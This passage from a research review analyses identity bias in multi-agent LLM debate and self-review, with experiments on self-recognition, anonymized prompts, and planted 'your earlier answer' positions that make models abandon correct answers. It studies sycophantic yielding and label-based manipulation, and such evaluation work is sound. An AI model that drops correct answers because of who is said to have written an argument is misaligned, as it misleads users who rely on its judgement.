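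St. Amand and colleagues tested up to 21 models and attribute much of the disagreement between such studies to the format of the test. Models generally recognized their own writing better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone, and better when the texts were quoted in a user's message than when they appeared in earlier assistant turns. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) cites a similar finding by Leinonen and Denny that GPT-4o's detection of its own text varied with the framing of the prompt, the length of the response and stylistic instructions. Anonymizing a draft by moving it out of the assistant's turn removes the implied authorship, but models recognized their own writing best when a prompt quoted two texts side by side.

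Some of this apparent recognition is a judgement of quality. The models in St. Amand and colleagues' tests tended to attribute the better text to themselves, so they did well against weaker models and fell below chance against stronger ones. Quality probably doesn't explain all of it. In the side-by-side user format, 21 of 23 model configurations had a fitted accuracy above chance against a rival with an equal score on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by human votes. For 17 of them, the whole 95% interval was above chance. A stricter check using only closely matched pairs had too few samples to settle the question.

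Debating agents are never asked whether they wrote a text, so their ability to answer that question may not be what matters. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured recognition without asking for it. Five instruction-tuned models of 27 to 72 billion parameters read their own and other models' answers to the same 20 prompts. The researchers recorded the entropy of each model's next-word predictions, which is low when the model is confident about what comes next. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. For Llama-3.1-70B, this was true in assistant turns, in user turns and without chat formatting, so moving the text to another turn would not have removed the cue.

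The effect was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) at about 70 billion. Leakage through style may therefore be a smaller problem in debates among 7- or 8-billion-parameter models than in pipelines built on large ones, although G. and Lindsey did not test any models near the current frontier. The effect also depended on training. OLMo-3 32B has public checkpoints from each stage of its training. After supervised fine-tuning, it showed the effect only in assistant turns. After further training on preferences, it also showed the effect in user turns and unformatted text.

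G. and Lindsey didn't measure yielding, and lower entropy is not the same as greater trust. But their result makes Bai and colleagues' near-chance scores less reassuring. Llama-3.1-70B could also report when somebody else had written the opening of its reply, using a different internal mechanism from the one behind the entropy effect. A model might therefore fail an explicit test and still process its own text differently from other text.

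*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible mechanism for explicit recognition, in which a model compares a text with its own prior intention. A fresh prompt removes that intention, but the model may form much the same one again when it reads the question.

### Paraphrasing

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to remove the style cue itself. They had models judge pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to reading-comprehension questions, and focused on cases where the judge's own answer was the wrong one. In those cases, judges tended to prefer the answer they identified as their own (a correlation of 0.63).

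Another model then replaced two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. This lowered self-recognition and made the judges more likely to pick the correct answer, but the gains were modest. Mistral-Small's accuracy on these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and gpt-oss-20b's from 28.3% to 31.4%. Across all cases, gpt-oss-20b still identified its own answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% before the edit. Human raters found the original and edited answers equally good, so worse writing doesn't seem to explain the change in preference.

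Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough rewrite, in which the judge paraphrased the competitor's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. Self-recognition and self-preference both increased instead of falling. They attribute this to the judge picking the answer it agreed with once the two no longer differed in style.

The same thing could happen in a debate. An agent that would answer "eleven" again on a second attempt can guess that the text arguing for eleven is its own, whoever worded it. If the agent favours eleven because it already believes that answer, the effect belongs to the formula's belief term and isn't biased yielding. The agent is biased only if it also gives the text extra weight because it thinks the text is its own.

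Paraphrasing has another drawback in experiments, because the definition of biased yielding requires the text to stay the same. The safest version would have a third model rewrite both texts and a program check that the final answers haven't changed. The check can be stricter for code. Mahbub and Feng also had an outside model restyle Python solutions, ran the old and new versions on the tests supplied with each problem, and discarded the 2% whose outputs differed. Restyling lowered self-recognition in seven of the twelve pairings of judge and competitor, left it unchanged in three, and raised it in two, once from 33% to 56%.

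### An anonymized review hand-off

In a pipeline like Tanveer's, with one author agent and one reviewer, the operations could fit together like this:

1. The author answers the fence question. The orchestrator stores the draft under an identifier, along with the model's name and the prompt.
2. The reviewer receives the question and the draft in a fresh prompt with no author's name, and writes a critique.
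3. The orchestrator stores the critique as written, then makes an edited copy without names, roles or forms of address. "You counted one post too many" becomes "The solution counts one post too many".
4. The orchestrator starts a new conversation with the author model. A single user message contains the question, the draft under the heading "Proposed solution", the critique under the heading "Comment", and a request for a final answer.
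5. The author model answers, and the orchestrator matches the answer to the stored draft and critique.

In step 4, the author sees a solution and a comment with nothing to show who wrote either. The log has to record what this prompt leaves out: the writer of each message, the original and edited wording, the order of the texts, and the answers before and after. Without those records, nobody could calculate Conformity and Obstinacy or find out which reviewer does the most damage. The people who run the system can still see the source when the agent can't. The orchestrator could also use the log to pass on a critic's past accuracy without naming the critic.

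An author that must revise its own draft is still harder to blind than a debater. A debater reads two complete answers of the same kind and can't tell from their form which is its own. A draft and a critique look different, so the author can always tell which text is the objection, even if they are shuffled. The usual instruction, "revise your solution", also reveals who wrote the draft, so the instruction in step 4 is only to give a final answer. The reviewer could write a complete rival solution instead of a critique, which would turn the revision into a debate round, but the author would then have to find the disputed step by itself.

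If the author and reviewer are different models, the draft is also the only text in the author's style, whereas copies of one model debating each other all write in the same style.

In longer tasks, starting a new conversation to hide the source can discard information the agent needs. The fence question avoids this problem because it contains everything the author model needs to count the posts. But a coding agent that has worked on a bug for an hour has a context full of files it read, tests it ran and fixes it abandoned. If the orchestrator keeps that history, the earlier assistant turns make it obvious who wrote the draft. Without it, the agent may accept a critique that recommends a fix it has already tried and found not to work. A neutral list of the test results might preserve most of the useful information, but the agent's notes and reasoning are harder to pass on without revealing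 their author. G. and Lindsey leave open how self-recognition behaves when a model's own text alternates with tool outputs and files, as it does in such tasks.

Hiding only the critic is easier. The author's context still includes its history and shows that it wrote the draft, but every critique appears in the same position and under the same heading, whether it came from a peer, a user or the author's self-review. This would deal with all three rows of the fence table, except for differences in style, but would not remove any bias the author has toward its own draft. A user's change of requirements should stay outside the scheme, because the author must be able to identify it as the user's.

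## What happened when labels were removed from debates

Choi and colleagues compared the standard and anonymized prompts in debates among five copies of the same model, with each copy assigned one peer. They ran this comparison on five open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. All the models sampled at temperature 1.0, which is random enough for copies of the same model to disagree.

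The questions came from four benchmarks. They included all 198 questions in the "Diamond" subset of GPQA, all 272 professional-medicine test questions in MMLU, and random samples of 300 questions each from GSM8K and HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

### Results for five models

Each cell in the table gives Δ (Conformity minus Obstinacy) with labels shown, then with labels hidden. The IBC, in brackets, is the first value minus the second, apart from small rounding differences.

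| Model | GPQA | Medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B | 0.392 → 0.061 (0.331) | 0.435 → 0.027 (0.408) | 0.507 → −0.032 (0.539) | 0.124 → −0.096 (0.220) |
| Qwen-32B | 0.298 → 0.036 (0.262) | 0.608 → 0.024 (0.584) | 0.392 → 0.081 (0.311) | 0.036 → −0.054 (0.092) |
| Llama-8B | 0.124 → 0.026 (0.098) | 0.151 → −0.157 (0.307) | 0.261 → 0.009 (0.252) | 0.169 → 0.089 (0.080) |
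| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.040 → −0.036 (0.076) | 0.236 → 0.036 (0.200) | 0.180 → −0.069 (0.249) | 0.190 → 0.111 (0.079) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.005 → −0.082 (0.087) | −0.082 → −0.067 (−0.015) | 0.036 → −0.064 (0.100) | −0.302 → −0.157 (−0.145) |

The IBC is positive in 18 of the 20 cases, so the labels usually pushed agents towards their peers' answers. The effect was largest for Qwen-32B on the medical questions. With labels shown, its agents took the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and repeated their own in 19.2%. Hiding the labels changed these shares to 51.2% and 48.8%.

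The larger Qwen model was less biased than the smaller one on average over the four benchmarks, with an IBC of 0.31 against 0.37, but it was more biased on medicine. The benchmark made a clearer difference than model size. The average IBC over the five models was about 0.29 on both medicine and HellaSwag, 0.17 on GPQA and 0.07 on GSM8K. The GSM8K figure may be low because models can check school mathematics answers more easily themselves, although an IBC can also be low because an agent's beliefs are firm.

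Both negative values belong to Mistral-7B. Its −0.015 on medicine is practically zero. When labels were shown on GSM8K, its agents repeated their own answer in 53.5% of disagreements and took the peer's in 23.3%. Hiding the labels roughly halved the gap, from −0.302 to −0.157, but agents still repeated their own answer more often than they took the peer's.

Mistral's positive values on GPQA and HellaSwag are weak evidence of sycophancy. On both benchmarks, its agents were almost balanced with labels shown and leaned towards their own answers with labels hidden. Most of the IBC therefore comes from the hidden-label run, where the theory predicts no lean.

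Taken together, the hidden-label values look roughly as the theory predicts. Ten are above zero and ten below, with an average of −0.016. Their average distance from zero is 0.07, compared with 0.23 when labels are shown. The two furthest from zero are both −0.157, for Llama-8B on medicine and Mistral-7B on GSM8K.

### How many disagreements the figures rest on

Choi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results and do not report how many disagreements each figure is based on. The published decimals are precise enough to recover some of the counts. For Qwen-32B on medicine, the four shares of 0.800, 0.192, 0.512 and 0.488 equal 100, 24, 64 and 61 out of 125, and no smaller total produces all four. A multiple of 125 would also fit, but 125 is a plausible number of disagreements for five copies of a fairly accurate model on 272 questions. The same method gives 55 disagreements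 each for Qwen-32B on GSM8K and GPT-OSS-20B on medicine.

If those counts are right and the disagreements were independent, the IBC's standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) would be about 0.11 with 125 disagreements and 0.19 with 55. These figures are rough, since the real uncertainty is larger because several agents answered each question, but would be smaller if both runs started from the same first answers.

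The main result, 0.584, is about five standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be noise. The IBC of 0.200 for GPT-OSS-20B on medicine is only about one standard error from zero, and the 0.092 for Qwen-32B on GSM8K is about half of one, so either could be noise.

The count of 18 positive cases out of 20 is harder to attribute to chance. If labels had no effect and each sign were a coin toss, 18 or more would be positive about once in 5,000 tries. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these prompts push these models towards peers in general, but much less evidence about some of the individual combinations.

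Sampling error may not explain Llama-8B's hidden-label value of −0.157 on medicine. The value would be within two standard errors of zero if it came from fewer than about 150 independent disagreements. The count could well be higher, because an 8-billion-parameter model probably disagreed with itself more often than Qwen-32B did. A higher count would point to a departure from the set-up the theory assumes.

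### A second round, mixed personas and more peers

Choi and colleagues also found that the IBC was consistently higher after a second exchange than after the first. They conclude that distortions accumulate as a debate continues, although they tested only two rounds.

The belief model doesn't predict this rise if its weights are fixed. Each answer an agent reads adds to its total belief mass, so the same difference in weights should have a smaller effect in the second round. If the agent starts over each round, the effect should stay about the same.

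There are at least two possible explanations. The questions still in dispute after one exchange may be those on which the model's beliefs are weakest, so any label has more influence. The revised answers may also contain source cues of their own. In the infant case, the agent's revised answer under the standard prompt includes the words "the other agent suggested", and that phrase carries into the next round.

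A further test gave the five agents different system prompts, which described them as an assistant, a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. On the medical questions, the IBC was lower with mixed personas for all three models tested:

| Model | IBC, identical agents | IBC, mixed personas | Δ with labels hidden, mixed personas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B | 0.408 | 0.374 | 0.083 |
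| Qwen-32B | 0.584 | 0.390 | 0.055 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.200 | 0.122 | 0.071 |

Choi and colleagues' suggestion that diverse personas reduce identity bias is reasonable for Qwen-32B, whose Δ with labels shown fell from 0.608 to about 0.445. But for Qwen-7B, that Δ rose slightly, from 0.435 to 0.457, and IBC fell only because the hidden-label Δ rose from 0.027 to 0.083. The test used one model in five roles, so it can't show what happens when different models debate each other.

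The paper contradicts itself about how the number of peers affects identity bias. Its main text states that identity bias "can compound as the number of peers increases", but the appendix it cites reports a lower IBC for Qwen-7B with four disagreeing peers than with one. The main text may be referring to the identity term of the multi-peer formula, which includes ordinary majority pressure.

### Right answers lost and gained

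Conformity treats a switch from right to wrong in the same way as a switch from wrong to right. To separate them, Choi and colleagues define two more rates:

$$\text{Subversion} = P(\text{new wrong} \mid \text{own right},\ \text{peer wrong}),$$

$$\text{Correction} = P(\text{new right} \mid \text{own wrong},\ \text{peer right}).$$

In the fence example, if an agent correctly answers eleven but gives a wrong answer after reading a peer's argument for ten, the change counts toward Subversion. If an agent starts with ten and switches to eleven after reading a correct peer's response, the change counts toward Correction.

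A debate should have low Subversion and high Correction. Hiding the labels made agents less willing to follow their peers and generally reduced both rates, but Subversion fell by a larger proportion in most combinations of model and benchmark. Choi and colleagues again highlight Qwen-32B on medicine, where Subversion fell by 64.3% and Correction by 14.9%. They take this as evidence that anonymization makes debate more trustworthy.

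Relative changes can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose hiding the labels lowers Subversion from 60% to 40% and Correction from 80% to 60%. Both rates fall by 20 percentage points, but Subversion falls by a third and Correction by a quarter. The agents have become less willing to switch but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This equal fall in percentage points is what the belief model predicts. With two possible answers and a constant total weight *S*, the rates are

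$$\text{Subversion} = \frac{a_{\text{wrong}} + w_j}{S}, \qquad \text{Correction} = \frac{a_{\text{right}} + w_j}{S},$$

where the two *a* terms are the agent's prior masses on the wrong and the right answer. Hiding the labels replaces the peer's weight $w_j$ with the average of $w_i$ and $w_j$. Both rates contain $w_j$ in the same way, so both fall by half the IBC. If Correction was higher to begin with, Subversion falls by the larger proportion automatically. A larger proportional fall in Subversion is therefore weak evidence that agents have started to judge arguments better.

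Qwen-32B's results on medicine don't match the model's prediction that Subversion and Correction would fall equally. If almost every disagreement there involved one right answer, Conformity is roughly the average of those two rates. Conformity was 0.800 with labels shown and 0.512 with labels hidden. Combining these values with the reported percentage falls suggests that hiding labels lowered Subversion from about 0.68 to 0.24 and Correction from about 0.92 to 0.78. These estimated falls are 44 and 14 points, while the model predicts 29 points for each.

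The belief model can't produce such unequal falls if the total weight is held constant. It could if *S* shrank by more than half when the labels were removed, which would mean the agents relied much more on their prior beliefs. The agents may instead have compared the two arguments more carefully, as Choi and colleagues suggest. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why accuracy hardly moved

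Accuracy stayed largely unchanged after anonymization for the three models that Choi and colleagues compared on this measure, Qwen-7B, Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. They argue that this is to be expected and support the argument with a proof.

The proof shows that an agent's belief is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Suppose an agent gives answer *k* with probability $p_k$ and has a total belief mass of *Z*, so its mass on *k* is $Z p_k$. It then reads its own answer and its peer's, which have a combined weight of *W*. If both answers come from the same distribution, each is *k* with probability $p_k$. On average, the share of *W* that goes to *k* is therefore also $p_k$, however the agent divides *W* between itself and its peer. The expected new probability is

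$$\frac{Z p_k + W p_k}{Z + W} = p_k.$$

In a particular debate, an agent with a 75% chance of being right can become more or less confident, but its expected chance stays at 75%. Hiding the labels changes only how the agent divides *W*, which does not affect that expected chance. The proof extends an earlier one in *Debate or Vote*, where every answer had equal weight.

Its main premise is that all agents draw their answers from the same distribution. This is plausible for copies of one model before they have read anything. After one exchange, copies that read different answers no longer hold the same beliefs, and each agent's expected belief moves towards its peer's. The group's average belief can still stay constant if all agents are equally influential.

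The premise fails when a weak model debates a strong one. The weak model is then likely to improve by reading its peer's answers, and how much it improves depends on the weight it gives them relative to its own. Hiding the labels could raise or lower accuracy in such a group.

The proof also models each answer as a draw from a distribution and leaves out the reasoning that comes with it. Real agents can do better than this model if they recognize a good argument. Even then, accuracy might barely change, because most agents already agree with their peers.

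Let *f* be the share of cases in which an agent is right and its peer is wrong, counting each agent on each question as one case. For copies of one model, the reverse situation is equally common on average. If all other cases stay the same,

$$\text{change in accuracy} \approx f \times (\text{Correction} - \text{Subversion}).$$

All the numbers in this example are invented. In 1,000 cases, 50 agents are right and disagree with a peer who is wrong, while 50 are wrong and disagree with a peer who is right.

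| Condition | Subversion | Correction | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels shown | 60% | 80% | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Labels hidden, equal falls | 40% | 60% | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Labels hidden, Subversion falls further | 30% | 70% | 15 | 35 | 20 |

When the two rates fall equally, hiding the labels prevents the loss of ten right answers but also prevents ten corrections, so accuracy doesn't change. In the last row, Subversion halves and the agents are plainly better at choosing between a right and a wrong answer, but this adds only ten right answers per 1,000, or one percentage point.

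The reconstructed figures for Qwen-32B on medicine give a similar estimate. The model had about 125 disagreements in 1,360 cases, which makes *f* about 4.6%. A 64% fall in Subversion would then raise the accuracy of individual agents by about 1.4 percentage points, or about four of the 272 questions. The closing vote could reflect only part of that gain, because an agent's changed answer affects the result only when it changes the majority.

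Subversion can therefore fall by a large amount while accuracy stays the same. A benchmark score is a poor way to detect that drop when agents rarely disagree. But the drop did little for someone who only wants better final answers on these benchmarks.

The formula ignores answer changes that agents make without reading any disagreement, and these can be common. In the five-agent experiment of *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents changed their answer in 1,923 of 5,200 cases when they reconsidered it without seeing anything from their peers. The belief model also includes such changes. For two agents that each have a mass of 3 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, with weights of 1, right-against-wrong disagreements add 6.25 percentage points to accuracy. Pairs that were both wrong add about 3.1 points by chance, and pairs that were both right subtract about 9.4. The total is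 zero, as the martingale proof requires.

In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) derive a related condition for a generator that proposes an answer and a critic that challenges it. Debate helps when the chance of fixing a wrong output exceeds the chance of spoiling a correct one. Unlike in a debate between identical agents, correct outputs may be much more common than wrong ones. A generator that is right 80% of the time gives the critic four correct outputs it could spoil for every wrong one it could fix. The critic must therefore judge more than 80% of outputs correctly, and a higher share if some errors can't be fixed.

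Anonymization also makes agents lose some correct answers. Choi and colleagues examined five GPQA questions on which a Llama-8B agent began with the right answer and kept it under the standard prompt but lost it under the anonymized one. In four, the agent considered the opinions equally and settled on a wrong answer. In the fifth, it reasoned at great length and never stated a final answer.

They attribute these failures to limitations of the base model, such as susceptibility to persuasive but flawed arguments, and not to anonymization. They may be right, but they attribute the opposite cases, in which the agent lost a right answer under the standard prompt, to identity cues. Both sets are selected transcripts from a model with random sampling. Anonymization could also cause such failures in an agent with some self-bias, because the "own" label had helped it keep its right answers as well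 as its wrong ones.

### Tests on other models

All five models in the experiment are open-weight and have at most 32 billion parameters, and four date from 2024. Tests on larger commercial models exist, but they hide different cues and measure different outcomes.

Dietrich's adaptation of the IBC comes closest in method. When the agents could see model names, their scores for political statements moved towards their peers' scores by an average of 0.644 points for GPT-5.2, 0.407 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.220 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hiding the names in the peers' messages changed these averages by less than 0.02, so those names evidently did not cause most of the movement.

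Dietrich hid which model had written each message, but the agents still knew which scores were their own. Choi and colleagues hid which answers were an agent's own, so Dietrich's result is not a failed replication of theirs. An agent could be unaffected by the name "GPT-5.2" and still treat its own earlier answer differently from other agents' answers.

Parmar and colleagues replaced the role labels of a generator and a critic with neutral identifiers. Claude 4 Sonnet performed 50 data-cleaning tasks, and the researchers measured the share of its proposed operations that referred to existing columns. This share was 2.2 percentage points higher with anonymization, a difference well within the range of chance (*p* = 0.39). With 50 tasks, the experiment was likely to detect only moderate or large effects, so a small benefit or harm remains possible.

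*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) isolates attribution more directly, using models that act as judges. Attributing the same content to named people lowered the average blind rating of the final answers by 0.07 to 0.15 points. Adding authority labels lowered it by a further 0.03 to 0.04 points, while repeating the content had little effect. The named condition also changed the apparent number of speakers, so the names alone may not account for the drop.

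The result that conflicts most directly with Choi and colleagues' main finding comes from another small model, Qwen3.5-9B. When Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two answers, it favoured whichever answer was labelled "own". Choi and colleagues found the opposite preference in 18 of 20 cases, including all eight for the older Qwen models.

The models belong to different generations, and training may have changed the preference. Agents under Choi and colleagues' standard prompt may also have simply been following its closing instruction to consider the peer's opinion. Running the label swap on Qwen2.5, with an instruction that covers both answers equally, would help separate the two explanations.

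## Objections labelled as the model's own earlier output

In the last row of the fence table, the argument for ten posts appears under the heading "Your own review of this answer". Prompts like this are routine in self-review, where one model drafts, criticizes and revises. In Choi and colleagues' debates, agents usually gave less weight to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as a peer's, so the heading should make the agent less likely to abandon its answer of eleven. In three experiments from 2026, however, text usually gained influence when it was labelled as the model's own.

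### Swapping the labels on two answers

Batra and colleagues swapped the labels in first-round prompts from debates among three copies of a model, using cases where at least one peer disagreed with the agent. In the fence example, the swapped prompt would label the agent's argument for eleven as another agent's, and the peer's argument for ten as the agent's own most recent opinion.

The agent did not get to write a new response. The researchers added the opening words of a final answer to the prompt and read off the probability that the model gave to each option. For the two disputed answers, they calculated

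$$m = \ln \frac{p(\text{ten})}{p(\text{eleven})}.$$

*m* is measured in logits. When *m* is zero, the two answers are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of ten against eleven by about 2.7. If an agent gives ten a 20% chance and eleven an 80% chance, the odds are one to four and *m* is −1.39.

The table gives the change in *m* when the label on the peer's text changes from "peer" to "own". The fourth column applies this change to the agent that started at 20%.

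| Model | Effect of the "own" label (logits) | Factor on the odds | A 20% chance becomes | Effect of position (logits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.749 | 2.1 | 35% | −0.019 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.086 | 3.0 | 43% | 0.024 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.302 | 3.7 | 48% | −0.032 |

The label had 39 to 45 times the effect of position. These ratios are so large mainly because position had almost no effect, so the logits are a better measure of the label's effect.

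We can't tell from an average in logits how many answers would change. If an agent gives the answer ten a 1 in 400 chance, Qwen's shift raises that to about 1 in 190, and the agent still answers eleven practically every time. Batra and colleagues don't report how often the swap changed the most likely answer.

The swap also labels the peer's text as the agent's own and the agent's text as the peer's, so the result could come from the agent's extra trust in text labelled as its own, distrust of peers, or both. Separating these effects requires a version of the objection with no stated author.

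### The same wrong argument, anonymous or "produced by you"

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, included such a version. They sampled 2,052 questions from all 57 subjects of MMLU and tested seven models in two stages:

1. In a separate session, the model receives an instruction to argue for a wrong option in one, three, five or ten sentences. If it refuses, the experiment drops that item.
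2. In a new session, the model answers the question normally. If it answers correctly, the next user message contains the wrong argument and asks for the correct answer again.

The model may reason in writing before giving its final answer. In the anonymous condition, the message says only that "this reasoning supports another choice". The own-label condition is identical except that the message adds that "this reasoning was produced by you in a separate earlier session". The table shows how often each model abandoned its correct answer, averaged over the four argument lengths. The odds ratios are calculated from those rates.

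| Model | Anonymous | Labelled as own | Difference (points) | Factor on the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 2.9 | 1.2 |
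| Average | 48.7% | 55.7% | 7.1 | |

The "own" label increased yielding in every model, though by very different amounts. Llama-3.1-8B's yielding rose by only half a percentage point, but the model already abandoned nearly all its answers without the label, so there were few left for the label to change. Its odds of yielding rose about as much as Qwen3.5-35B's. Gemma-4-26B's yielding barely rose, even though the model kept many of its answers without the label.

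Part of the increase may be a reasonable response to false evidence. The note tells the model that it wrote the argument when it faced the same question, which suggests that it once concluded the wrong option was right. If that were true, the model would have a reason to doubt its current answer, since an equally capable solver had disagreed. But the model argued for that option because the researchers told it to. The experiment has no condition in which the note credits the argument to another copy of the model, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from the word "you".

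The anonymous version also carries a source cue, because it appears in the user's turn. So the experiment compares an argument labelled as the model's own with an unattributed argument that a user passes on.

Who actually wrote an argument had a much less consistent effect than who was said to have written it. In a further test, Nikeghbal and colleagues kept the ten-sentence arguments anonymous and replaced each model's own arguments with those of the other six models. The average flip rate, the share of answers that models abandoned, barely changed, from 50.2% to 48.6%. Qwen3.5-4B yielded more to its own arguments than to others' (71.9% against 61.7%), while Qwen3.5-9B yielded slightly less to its own (45.8% against 48.8%). These differences combine any effect of recognising style with the effect of some models writing better arguments. The model being challenged accounted for 76.7% of the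 variation in flip rates, and the model that wrote the argument accounted for 12.0%.

### A view held by the model, the user or another AI

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, compared three stated sources for a different answer, with no argument given for it. They gave eight models moral dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get the last hospital bed, and asked for a position from 1 to 7. They then asked again in a fresh prompt that included a different position and said whose it was. The added line read "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3", with "your" changed to "the user's" or "another AI assistant's" for the other two sources.

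All three versions are fabricated, since the model had never preferred that position. Wang and Koch counted the model as having adopted the position if it became more probable than the one the model originally preferred.

| Model | "Your" answer | The user's answer | Another AI's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.2% |
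| Phi-4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% |

Every model adopted the position more often when it was labelled as the model's own than when it was labelled as another AI's. The adoption rate under the user label usually fell between those two, but it tied with the rate under the model's own label for Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, and was slightly below the rate under the other-AI label for Qwen3.7-Max.

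Wang and Koch conclude that attribution matters much less in newer models. The gap between the "own" and "another AI" labels does shrink, from between 31 and 74 percentage points in the first three rows to between 5 and 27 in the rest. But several newer models rarely adopted the planted position under any label, which leaves less room for a gap. The "own" label multiplied the odds of adoption by a little over four both in DeepSeek-V3.2, which they count as older, and in Qwen3.7-Max, which they count as newer. Phi-4 also weakens the evidence for the trend, because the paper groups it with the newer models here and with the older ones in its first study. GPT-5.4's small gap is better evidence of a real change, since its odds rose by a factor of only about 1.8.

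A follow-up on 20 dilemmas and four models added a neutral line, "An earlier response to this question was", and showed that most of the effect comes from the word "your". GPT-4o adopted the planted position in 80.6% of cases with the full "own" wording, in 13.3% with only "your" removed, and in 10.8% with the neutral line. In the same dilemmas, it adopted another AI's position 12.9% of the time. GPT-4o therefore gives extra weight to a position with the "own" label, while the "another AI" label changes little compared with no label. Qwen3.7-Max showed the same pattern (32.5% with the "own" label, 10.0% with either of the other two).

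The label had much more effect on whether a model adopted a position than on whether it kept it. Each time a model adopted a position, Wang and Koch repeated the attribution and added an argument for the model's original favourite. GPT-4o still preferred the planted position in about 24% of those cases, whichever of the three sources the prompt named. The cases are not fully comparable across sources, because a model that adopts a position attributed to another AI may have been closer to it from the start.

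### One model, two preferred labels

Llama-3.1-8B appears both in the anonymization experiment and in the label swap, with opposite results. Choi and colleagues' belief model can't reconcile the two. Suppose an agent has the same belief mass *a* on both disputed answers, with weight $w_i$ for text labelled as its own and $w_j$ for text labelled as a peer's. The odds of the peer's answer are $(a + w_j)/(a + w_i)$ before the swap and the inverse after it, so the swap shifts the margin by

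$$2 \ln \frac{a + w_i}{a + w_j}.$$

This is positive only if $w_i$ is larger than $w_j$. The IBC has the numerator $w_j - w_i$, so it is positive only if $w_j$ is larger. A single pair of weights can't make both positive, but both are positive for Llama-3.1-8B.

The two results are also similar in size. A shift of 1.086 logits means that an otherwise undecided agent would choose the text labelled as its own about 63% of the time and the other text 37%, which would make Conformity minus Obstinacy about −0.26. Choi and colleagues measured positive values, between 0.12 and 0.26, for this model with labels shown. Those values come directly from the labelled run, so noise in the hidden-label run can't explain the conflict.

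Qwen2.5-7B shows a similar reversal. It had some of the largest preferences for the peer label in the anonymization experiment, yet in Wang and Koch's experiment it adopted every position labelled as its own and only 61.2% of those labelled as another AI's. The four experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Favoured label | When the answer is read | Questions | What the agent compares |
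| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choi and colleagues | Usually peer | After written reasoning | Science, medicine, common sense, arithmetic | Its own answer and one peer's |
| Batra and colleagues | Own | Before any reasoning | Knowledge, values, safety | Its own answer and two peers' |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | Own, against anonymous | After optional reasoning | MMLU exam questions | Its own answer and one wrong argument |
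| Wang and Koch | Own | Before any reasoning | Moral dilemmas | One planted position |

### Testing the explanations

Order is the easiest explanation to rule out. Choi and colleagues' standard prompt has a fixed order, but in the swap experiment, moving the "own" slot changed Llama's margin by only 0.024 logits, which shifts an even choice by about half a percentage point. The conflict is many times larger. Order could still matter if it had an effect only while the agent was writing, but neither experiment gives a reason to expect that.

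**The number of peers** is also an unlikely cause. Agents in the swap experiment read two peers instead of one, but the second peer's text and label stayed the same when the researchers exchanged the other two texts. Any pressure from that peer was present before and after the swap and should mostly cancel out. Choi and colleagues also report that identity bias persisted when they added peers.

Agents yield more when more peers oppose them. In another of Wang and Koch's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in its initial position fell below 50% in 65.5% of cases when one of three peers opposed it, and in 93.0% when all three did. But the prompts always marked the agent's own statement with "you", so this doesn't show which label the agent favoured.

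The choice of questions could still explain Llama's result. Two thirds of the benchmark questions in the swap experiment are about values and safety, and Batra and colleagues give only one label effect per model, pooled over all the questions. Suppose a third of the prompts were knowledge questions on which Llama favoured the peer label by 0.3 logits. The other prompts would then need an average shift of about 1.8 logits towards "own" to produce the reported figure. That would be a large difference between subjects, but the published data can't rule it out.

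But knowledge questions don't reverse the preference in every model. The flip experiment used MMLU, which includes the professional-medicine subject used in the anonymization experiment, and the "own" label still increased yielding. For Llama-3.1-8B, yielding was too close to the ceiling for the increase to be conclusive.

A difference in when the answer is read fits the conflict better. The swap records Llama's preference before it writes anything, while the debates record its answer at the end of a full response. In Batra and colleagues' separate test of early answers, the early reading matched the final answer 97% of the time when Llama went on to keep its answer, but only 52.4% of the time when it went on to change its answer in a debate. An early reading therefore misses many of the cases in which Llama abandons its own answer, and could overstate its final preference for the "own" label.

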